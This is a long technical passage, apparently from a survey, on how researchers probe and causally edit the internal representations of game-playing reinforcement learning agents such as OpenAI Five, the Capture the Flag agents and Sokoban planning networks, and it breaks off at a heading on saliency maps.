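A powerful probe can also compute a feature itself, which the researcher then attributes to the agent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features that the original network does not use. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assign random labels to the inputs, so that a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They then subtract the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. In their tests on language models, probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from a representation in the model ELMo as from a random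 representation, but selectivity was much higher for the ELMo representation.

Two more comparisons are useful for game-playing agents. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much information a probe can read before any learning, and probing the agent's raw inputs shows whether the network has made that information easier to read.

When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They scrambled the numbers describing the cart and pole with a nonlinear transformation that can be undone. A linear probe then recovered the original numbers poorly, while a nonlinear probe recovered them fully.

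### OpenAI Five's hidden state decoders

Most earlier probes of reinforcement learning agents were linear and decoded the current state of the game. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) built small neural networks, which they call hidden state decoders, to predict future events from the LSTM's hidden state. The decoders predicted, among other things, whether the team would win, how much gold a hero would collect, where it would go, whether it would soon kill or die, and which buildings each side would destroy.

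Some of these predictions also affected decisions in the game. The program that drafted heroes used the predicted chance of winning. The hand-written purchasing rules used a prediction of how each hero would rank in wealth within its team, because human teams usually leave buying shared items, such as wards, to their poorest heroes.

To train a decoder, Raiman and colleagues needed to label each step of a game with what happened later, such as when each tower fell. They could have saved complete games and labelled them afterwards, but OpenAI's training system worked on slices of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for a game to finish. They also suspected that a decoder trained on a fixed collection of games would generalise poorly or fail to capture how the agent reconsiders its initial plan.

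They built the labels backwards instead. Let x(t) be 1 if the tower falls at the next step and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a discount slightly below 1. The label at step t is then

y(t) = max(γ · y(t+1), x(t))

The label is 1 just before the tower falls, γ one step earlier, γ² one step before that, and so on, so it is close to 0 if the tower will stand for a long time. For quantities that accumulate, such as gold, the researchers replaced the maximum with a sum, y(t) = γ · y(t+1) + x(t).

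The discount was 1 − 1/900, which corresponds to a horizon of two minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the agent's own rewards at the end of training. A tower that will fall in 60 seconds is 450 steps away, so its label is

(1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 30 seconds the label is about 0.78, and at 90 seconds about 0.47.

Those 450 steps do not fit into a slice of 256, so the tower is still standing when the slice ends, with 194 steps to go. The training program uses the decoder's own estimate at that point in place of the remaining steps. If the estimate is right, at about 0.81, discounting it over 256 steps gives 0.75 × 0.81, or 0.61 again. If the estimate is only 0.40, the label at the start of the slice is 0.30, which is too low. As with value functions, the decoder first has to learn from slices in which a tower falls, and its better estimates then improve the labels in earlier slices.

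A decoder's output mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.61 could mean that the tower is certain to fall in 60 seconds, or that it has a 78% chance of falling in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the building predictions as calibrated probabilities.

OpenAI also stopped the training algorithm from tracing errors from nearly all of the decoders back into the LSTM. An error about a tower therefore changed only the decoder and did not train the agent to make its hidden state more informative about towers. The exception was the decoder for the chance of winning, whose errors did reach the rest of the agent, with a very small weight, "for historical reasons".

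### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They used 4,000 other games to choose how high an output had to be to count as a prediction. They measured recall, which is the share of actual events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that came true.

They repeated the test with versions of the agent from different stages of training. Predictions of which buildings the agent's own team would destroy reached their best by about version 10,000, while predictions of which ones the enemy would destroy kept improving until the last version, 56,000. The hidden states of later versions also allowed correct predictions further ahead. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance.

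These lead times come from the earliest correct prediction of each event, so they do not measure how often the decoder raised false alarms that far ahead. The comparison between versions does show that training made the hidden state more informative. But Raiman and colleagues report no decoder trained on the agent's raw observations, so it is hard to tell how much of the future anyone could have predicted from the heroes' positions and health.

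In the first game of the match against OG, the agent's heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower, and the decoders' estimates that they would help to destroy it rose. The estimates fell back to zero when OG's heroes arrived and chased the pair away. Half a minute later, the agent's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower without them. At another tower, all five of the agent's heroes attacked together, but a few defenders appeared just before it fell. Most of the attackers chased the defenders a fair distance, and the estimates for those attackers dropped.

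Other predictions stayed accurate for longer. In the first game, the decoders predicted that the team would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictions included towers inside OG's base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later.

### Whether a predictable attack is a planned one

The rise and collapse of the estimate at the first tower look like a plan that the agent formed and then gave up. Berner and colleagues cautiously write that the two heroes "plan perhaps" to kill the tower. A human commentator's estimate might have risen and fallen in the same way without the commentator intending to attack anything.

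An agent can have information about a future event without intending it. The same hidden state that can be used to predict which towers the team will destroy can also be used to predict which of the team's own buildings the enemy will destroy, and when a hero is likely to die. Nobody would infer that the agent intends these losses. In one sequence, the estimated likelihood of death was high for a hero that then narrowly escaped, and it fell as the hero got away.

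One possible reply is that the test games were self-play, so the enemy was a copy of the same network. Perhaps the hidden state predicts the enemy's attacks because it contains what the agent would do in the enemy's place. That would be an interesting discovery about how the agent anticipates opponents, but the predicted attack would still be the enemy's.

The hidden state might describe only the present, such as that a hero is healthy, friendly soldiers are ahead of it and the enemy is far away, without containing a forecast. In the training games, such situations often end with an attack on a tower, and the decoder could learn this connection by itself. Even an agent that always hit whatever was closest would be fairly predictable a minute ahead, since heroes walk at a limited speed and the lanes lead to towers. The decoders' success is therefore compatible with both planning and opportunism,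 the two possibilities OpenAI raised.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* identifies a related problem with testing probes on an agent's own games. The agent's habits limit which situations come up, and this alone can make some facts easy to predict. The study therefore adds a second probe, trained on random play. For OpenAI Five, random play would hardly ever produce an organised attack, but researchers could start the agent from unusual positions where its habits don't make the answer predictable.

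Raiman and colleagues support the stronger reading by arguing that the LSTM's memory is one of the only mechanisms that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches of play, so it should contain information about future plans. But continuity in the game itself could also keep the actions consistent. A hero halfway to a tower will be in nearly the same place at the next step, with the same items and nearly the same health, so a policy that chose each action from the current situation alone could continue in the same direction. A better test would compare moments when the visible situation is nearly the same but the hidden states differ, and check whether this difference predicts which tower the team attacks. Showing that the difference guides the attack would still require a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe what the agent does.

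The predictions can be useful whichever interpretation is right. OpenAI showed them to human players in a cooperative game so the players could see where their computer-controlled teammates were likely to go.

### What the Capture the Flag agents had learned

Reading facts about the present from an agent's activations raises fewer questions about planning. DeepMind ran a large study of this kind on agents that play Capture the Flag in the first-person game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a player who gets tagged drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The agent, called FTW ("For The Win"), sees only the picture on its screen, and the map changes from game to game, so it has to work out for itself much of what OpenAI Five receives as a list of numbers.

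In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. They trained a logistic regression probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations. They divided the games into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the groups.

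The researchers rated each probe by how often it gave a higher score to a situation where the feature was present than to one where it was absent. Guessing achieves 50%, however rare the feature is. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases achieved 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play. The researchers also probed an untrained FTW network and versions from different stages of training. Information about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation became readable later.

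Jaderberg and colleagues say that the agent "has knowledge of" a feature if a linear probe can read it accurately from the agent's internal state. This definition is convenient for an experiment but easy to meet. We can read the temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but few people would say that the thermometer knows it is cold. The comparisons with the untrained network and the self-play agent are more informative, because they show that training and design changed how much information about the game the agent's state contained.

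Some facts could be read from a single neuron in the network. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account written when *Science* published the work, describes one neuron that becomes active when the agent's flag is taken and another that becomes active when a teammate is holding a flag. The information about the teammate was spread over many neurons after about 45,000 training games, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000 games.

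To find such neurons, the researchers looked for the single neuron that best separated "yes" from "no", and accepted it if a simple cut-off on its activity was right in more than 97% of 450,000 steps. This test is easier to pass for rare events. If a teammate held the flag in only 2% of steps, always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time. But the researchers also plotted how active each neuron was in different situations, and the activity of the neurons they present differs clearly between those situations.

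The game displays the status of the flags on every player's screen. The researchers checked which parts of the picture affected a neuron for "an opponent is holding a flag". It responded first to the opponent carrying the flag and then, after someone had tagged that opponent, to the on-screen display. The neuron tracked the same fact through different visual cues. This is better evidence that the network represents the fact itself than a high probe score would be, since a probe could have relied on either cue alone.

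DeepMind never trained the agent to answer the 200 questions, but it did give the agent extra training tasks, such as predicting rewards, so learning to win was not the only thing that shaped its internal state. Raiman and colleagues found comparable evidence of learned game knowledge in OpenAI Five. The network represents each item and ability as a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how closely these lists pointed in the same direction. Pairs that do similar things in the game started out no more alike than other pairs but became more alike during training. The average over all pairs stayed near 0.03, where 1 means identical direction.

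### Predicting where other agents will go

Matiisen and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, asked whether an agent represents what other agents are about to do. In their game, which is far simpler than Dota 2, three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks. They earn the most reward when each landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide. The agents cannot communicate, so each has to find a landmark that the others will leave free.

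Each agent receives 14 numbers, which give its own speed and position and the directions and distances of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, froze them, and recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

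Their first results were misleadingly good. The agents had come to favour particular landmarks, and one ended up at the same landmark in 99% of episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. To address this, the researchers trained new agents whose order in the observations changed randomly between episodes, which made it much harder for the agents to rely on fixed habits.

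With these agents, the probe on the first hidden layer was right between 55% and 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and it improved as the episode went on. A probe on the raw observations did only slightly better than guessing, so the first layer had evidently transformed the inputs so that the other agents' destinations were easier to read. Predictions from the second layer, which is closer to the choice of action, were less accurate than those from the first.

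Matiisen and colleagues treat an intention as a plan to cover a particular landmark, and conclude that the agents learned to model one another's intentions. The result also has a simpler possible explanation. An agent usually goes to a landmark near it, so a network that computes which landmark is closest to each agent can predict fairly well where everyone will end up. A linear probe cannot calculate distances from the raw positions, which would explain why it did badly on the observations. The researchers suggest that the agents may assume others will go to a nearby landmark, since the probe on the activations did better than guessing even at the first step, before anyone had moved.

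A partner that walks past the nearest landmark to a more distant one would distinguish the two accounts. The study included partners with fixed targets, called "Sheldon" agents, but used them to measure teamwork and did not repeat the probe with them. Agents from the original training covered all three landmarks in 55% of episodes with their usual partners and 31% with Sheldon agents. With the random ordering, the figures were 43% and 40%. The original agents had relied heavily on their partners' habits, while the reordered agents, which were used in the main probing experiment, coped much better with unfamiliar partners.

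### A foraging agent that learned to report its position

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from research on animals to study plans that an agent might make for itself. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Like OpenAI Five, the agent is model-free and has a recurrent network, here with 512 hidden units.

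The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops, then went back to places where they had found food. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 of these trips and found that the agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, their source of food. They tended to avoid places where they had met predators. Agents without a recurrent network often got stuck in small loops and survived for much less time.

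To look for a plan, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to use the agent's current hidden state to predict its position some number of steps earlier or later. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode, tested them on the last 25%, and compared the error with a baseline calculated from how far the agent moves on average. The decoders beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. The researchers conclude that model-free agents can develop memory and planning without an explicit model of the world.

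However, the researchers had also trained the ForageWorld agent to output its current position relative to its starting point. When they removed this task, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions, so reward alone had not put this information in the hidden state. In OpenAI Five, blocking the corrections from most of the decoders was meant to keep this kind of extra training from shaping the hidden state.

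The extra task covered only the current position, so predicting later positions could still be a sign of planning. But an agent's current position is a good predictor of where it will be 50 steps later, particularly if it sleeps about a quarter of the time, as these agents did, and often returns to where it started. A stricter baseline would predict the future from the agent's current position, direction and need for food and sleep. If predictions from the hidden state were still more accurate, the hidden state would have to contain something more about where the agent was going.

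Removing the position task also made the agents do worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, and changed little about how they moved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the loss in large arenas to the agents' inability to represent their position. But most of the behaviour that looked like planning survived when linear decoders could no longer recover a position from the hidden state. Either the agents did not need that information for much of what they did, or they still had it in a form that a linear decoder could not recover.

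### Information that an agent may not use

The ForageWorld result illustrates a general limit of probes. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a high decoding score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the fact in question. For example, when a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, the model may represent only which word it is, and the probe may have learned which words are nouns. Similarly, a decoder that predicts an attack on a tower may be detecting where the heroes are standing.

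Control tasks do not solve this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. High selectivity rules out a probe that has merely memorised its answers, but a probe that predicts attacks from heroes' positions would also do well on real attacks and badly on random labels. A property that the network does encode may still not affect its behaviour.

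Probes can recover the current state perfectly from an agent that predicts the future badly. In another version of the cart and pole experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planning program an exact description of the current state but added errors to its predictions. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, while the program's performance got worse as the errors grew. The program planned with an explicit model, so the researchers could compare its predictions directly with what happened. OpenAI Five has no separate model to check in this way. To find out whether it uses the information a decoder can read, researchers need to change the hidden state itself.

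## Testing whether an internal plan causes the agent's actions

A network can carry information that doesn't affect what it does. Suppose an agent's hidden state contains just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the network calculates its preference for attacking as 3h₁ + 0h₂. If both numbers are usually high before an attack, a probe can predict attacks from either one. But only raising h₁ makes the agent attack more often.

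In a real network, information passes through thousands of weights over many steps, so researchers can't simply look up which numbers matter. Instead they use a causal intervention, which means that they change an internal activation and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted. A linear probe suggests what to change. If w is the list of weights the probe uses to detect a feature, the researcher can replace the hidden state h with

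h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength of the edit. This raises the probe's score by α|w|², so the hidden state now looks to the probe as though the feature were present.

In a good test, researchers predict the specific change that editing the agent's internal plan will cause, such as an attack on the left tower instead of the right one, and compare the result with equally large edits in random directions. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, because any network will behave differently if the disturbance is large enough.

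### Why the best evidence comes from Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in the main studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

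Sokoban is much easier to experiment with than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. The whole board is visible, nothing moves until the agent does, and the same move always has the same result. A researcher can build a level with exactly two routes and see whether an edit makes the agent switch between them. In Dota 2, opponents would react to any change, and two replays from the same moment would soon differ even without an edit because OpenAI Five draws its actions at random.

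The agent's network is also convenient to study. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Like OpenAI Five, it is model-free and uses LSTMs, but its hidden state is laid out like the board. In each of its three layers, every square has a set of numbers, which the network updates using the numbers of neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. It has 1.29 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five.

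Guez and colleagues already suspected that this network planned, because it solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move. But the extra time could also have helped if the network had learned some trick other than planning.

### Finding plans and watching them form

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of planning inside a DRC agent. They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions, so an agent without an explicit model of the game can qualify.

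The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square. They let it play levels to the end, then gave every square two labels. One label recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either label could be "never".

They then trained linear probes to predict these labels. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it needed 160 weights to choose between the five possible answers. Most squares are "never" squares, so they calculated a separate F1 score for each answer and averaged the scores. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely improved them but greatly improved the raw-board probes. The network had evidently combined information from around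 the board and stored the result at the square it concerned.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, which they call the agent's internal plan. They could watch this plan change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable, and over the next few ticks the arrows changed to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, arrows led two boxes to the same target until one of the routes switched to a free target.

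The researchers also tried situations that never came up in training. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the arrows shifted to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three of the five examples they show. Routes even formed on boards without the agent, although some later disappeared and the researchers could not explain why.

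These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The researchers designed the levels by hand and interpreted the arrows by eye, so the examples show that plans can change in sensible ways, but not how often they do.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the arrows affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Without edits, the agent took the shorter route.

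At every step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a movement direction at the start of the long route, either on the first square the agent would step onto or on the square where the box stood. They stopped adding it once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

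| Layer edited | Agent takes long path, trained probe | Agent takes long path, random probe | Box takes long route, trained probe | Box takes long route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits made the agent take the long path about 30% of the time, so merely disturbing the squares on the short path has some effect. The third-layer box result is more convincing because random edits there almost never worked.

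The movement edit covered only one square of the long route, yet the agent completed the rest. In the examples the researchers show, the arrows also switched to the long route within four steps. An edit that only forced the next move would not explain this. But the "never" edits kept discouraging the short route throughout the level. Without them, success fell considerably for the agent's own path and less for the box routes.

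Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play. In each level tested, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The unedited agent failed all 200 levels. Bush and colleagues added the directions for stepping into the corridor, pushing the first box out of the way, or both, and the agent could then solve levels it had failed. General disruption is unlikely to explain this, because it would rarely help an agent solve a puzzle.

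### More time before the first move

If the agent is searching for a plan, it should need more time when the important consequences are further away. The researchers tested this with corridors of 2 to 14 squares, making the agent stay still for up to five steps before it could act. Each "thinking step" gave the network three more ticks. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any extra time, but it needed three thinking steps to do the same with the longest. Longer corridors took more time because the arrows spread backwards from the box at the far end, and the agent's first move changed once they reached the entrance.

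In ordinary levels too, the agent's plan predicted what it later did more accurately as the extra ticks went by. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent saved during the first fifth of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read best also gained the most from thinking steps. Both could have improved because the agent was getting better at the game, so this is weaker evidence than the edits.

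### When a good predictor has little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested it on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. They also used a more precise edit. For a probe with weights p, it is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

The edit raises the score h·p to a chosen value α if the score is below α, and otherwise does nothing. The edit is the smallest change to the hidden state that achieves the desired score. For probes that choose between directions, the researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

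They report prediction as an F1 score from 0 to 100, and causal effect as the percentage of edits that changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
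| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figures are higher partly because the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box obviously stuck. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck.

The probe for the agent's direction predicted well, but fewer than one in ten edits based on it had the intended effect, so prediction and influence need separate tests. The probe for box directions predicted better and was far better at changing actions. It could also predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of box movements as the agent's plan.

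The weak result for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success of Bush and colleagues, whose edits changed the agent's path in more than 90% of their levels. But they built easier levels, edited a whole route instead of a single square, and used levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any. Later work on the same network found that its representation of the agent's own path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, so edits made regardless of whether it is pushing would often fail.

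When Taufeeque and colleagues successfully changed the agent's plan to a worse one and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. They suggest this may be because they edited only one square, leaving information on the other squares that contradicted the edit.

The agent also sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. The study's evidence suggests that training had rewarded these loops because they gave the network more time to compute before an irreversible push. Most loops occur near the start of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during loops than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also retrained it with the option of standing still for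 a smaller penalty, and it replaced much of its looping with waiting.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes and edits show that a plan exists and affects behaviour, but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this mechanism from the network's weights.

The hidden state has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a map of the board with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high activity on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. Some of the other channels show the next action or the positions of targets and boxes, and the researchers could not identify a pattern in 21.

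With these labels, they could read the plan without a probe. To check that the labels were right, they erased what selected channels had remembered from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because there are more path channels, they also repeated the test on a random 37 of them, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

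They then changed the channels' activity to see whether the agent would take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with best-case figures of 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels for the next action worked more than 98% of the time, but these channels hold a decision the network has nearly finished making, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

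The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way to every square. Consider a channel for "push right" along a single row of squares, and let R(x) be its activity at square x. Leaving out the LSTM's gates and all other channels, each update works roughly like this:

new R(x) = f·R(x−1) + b·R(x+1) + s(x)

The term with f extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from square x−1 will land on x and will probably need another push to the right from there. The term with b extends a route backwards, because a box that will be pushed right from square x+1 must first get to that square, perhaps from x. The last term, s(x), stands for signals from the board, which start routes near boxes and targets and are negative at obstacles.

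If a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 5, the board signals activate "push right" on square 1 and on square 4, from which a push would reach the target. The forward term then activates square 2 and the backward term activates square 3, which completes the route. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. The procedure therefore resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. The network also extends routes for several boxes at the same time, whereas an ordinary search program extends one at a time.

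The same kernels can remove a bad route. If a route runs into an obstacle, the negative signal there spreads back along the route and weakens the earlier moves, so an alternative can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Normally one route quickly suppressed the other, but when they set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

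This account also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Although training penalised every step, the path channels do not record how long a route is. The shorter route tends to prevail because its two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer one. They also strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, which allowed the network to keep longer routes stable and solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls.

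It is less clear whether this procedure counts as search. For Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), a search must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they found no representation of each plan's value and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones that took a standard search program more work. The path-channel study found that the network holds competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. But this mechanism has built-in biases, such as favouring down over right in a tie, and compares the strength of activations instead of calculating the reward each plan will earn. It evaluates plans only in a limited sense, which is enough to reject many routes that a box cannot take.

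The researchers found similar kernels and competition between routes in four other networks they trained separately, so the mechanism was not unique to one training run. They call their account partial because the unlabelled channels may also contribute.

### Editing agents that have a world model

Other agents have an explicit world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next. Researchers also need to test whether this model guides the agent's actions.

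Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Zhang measured the probes' accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A linear probe on IRIS's activations predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99. The paddle result is uninformative because a probe on the raw pixels did just as well. The ball result is more informative, since the same kind of probe completely failed to predict the ball's position from the pixels.

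Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations in Breakout along the probes' directions and measured how much its predictions for the next frame changed. The change grew steadily with the size of the shift, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the position the shift implied. The experiment did not test an agent's actions either. To match the Sokoban evidence, a researcher would have to shift the represented ball to the left and find that the agent moves its paddle left.

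DreamerV3, a widely used agent, trains its policy on sequences of future internal states that its world model predicts (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) studied how the agent stores information and acts on it later. They searched for small subnetworks, or circuits, that could perform the task alone, and found some that kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Adjusting the weights in such circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

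Even if a circuit can do the task, the full network may do it differently. The researchers also applied their circuits to partly trained versions of the agent, keeping only the selected weights, and these versions improved. Selecting weights can therefore add skill as well as reveal it. The successful edits are better evidence that the circuits influence behaviour, but they do not explain what each circuit computes the way the Sokoban study explains its kernels.

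An agent can have a world model without relying on accurate predictions from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3 and a similar agent, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards on simple control tasks even when their models predicted badly. To test this, they removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, then used only its world model to plan. For agents that had learned from images, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for the model's errors. The Sokoban agent, which has no built-in world model, therefore provides clearer evidence of acting on a plan than some agents that were built with a world model.

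### What a similar account of a real-time agent would need

Researchers would first have to find where a large agent stores its plans. In the Sokoban network, they could look for information about each square of the board at the matching position in the network's activations. OpenAI Five's LSTM has 4,096 units that do not correspond to places on the map, and any one plan may involve many of them. Researchers could start with OpenAI's decoders, but these are small neural networks, so they do not provide a single direction to add to the hidden state. Researchers could train linear probes to find one, or calculate a different edit for each situation.

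They would also need situations with two clear options. They could save a game at a moment when the team might attack either of two towers, edit the hidden state to favour one, and let the game continue. Because the agent chooses actions at random, they would have to repeat this many times with and without the edit and compare how often the team attacked each tower. A fixed opponent would help, but its reactions would still make the results harder to interpret as the game went on.

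An edit would have to last much longer than in Sokoban, because a plan to attack a tower in 60 seconds covers 450 of OpenAI Five's steps and the network updates its hidden state at each one. Each hero also has its own hidden state, so editing one could leave the other four with a different plan, much as editing a single Sokoban square left contradictory information on the rest of the board. If the teammates instead changed course to join the edited hero, that would reveal something about how the five copies coordinate.

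The test should also cover more than the next action. If an edit makes a hero take one step towards a tower, it may have affected only the choice of movement. The evidence for a plan would be stronger if, without further edits, the hero walked around an obstacle to reach the tower, waited for its soldiers and continued after a brief interruption. Edits of the same size in random directions should rarely produce this sequence.

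Thinking steps would be harder to use with OpenAI Five because Dota 2 continues while the agent computes, whereas a Sokoban agent can wait without the board changing. Researchers could freeze the game and feed OpenAI Five the same observation repeatedly, but it never encountered a frozen game in training, so if its play didn't improve, that would not show that it cannot plan.

Understanding the weights of OpenAI Five's LSTM would be harder still. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect 96 channels by hand, and the kernels between them had the same effect everywhere on the board. The LSTM has no such repeated structure. Researchers would need automated ways to find and label its parts, and would then need to test those labels by editing the network.

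ForageWorld might be a step between the two kinds of game, since it hides most of the map but has only one agent to study. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained that agent to report its position, they could read the position from its hidden state. Researchers could edit this position and see whether the agent sets off in the wrong direction for food it has already found. Bush and colleagues have reported preliminary probing results for a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, but they write that whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment "remains unanswered".

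## Explaining decisions with saliency maps, simpler models and descriptions of intent

The internal workings of most agents are harder to analyse than those of the Sokoban network, so researchers often explain an agent's decisions by studying its behaviour instead. Some change what the agent sees and record how its output changes. Others train a simpler program to imitate the agent, or describe its behaviour in terms of goals. These methods do not recover the network's computation, so a convincing explanation can still be wrong about the agent.

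### How a saliency map is made

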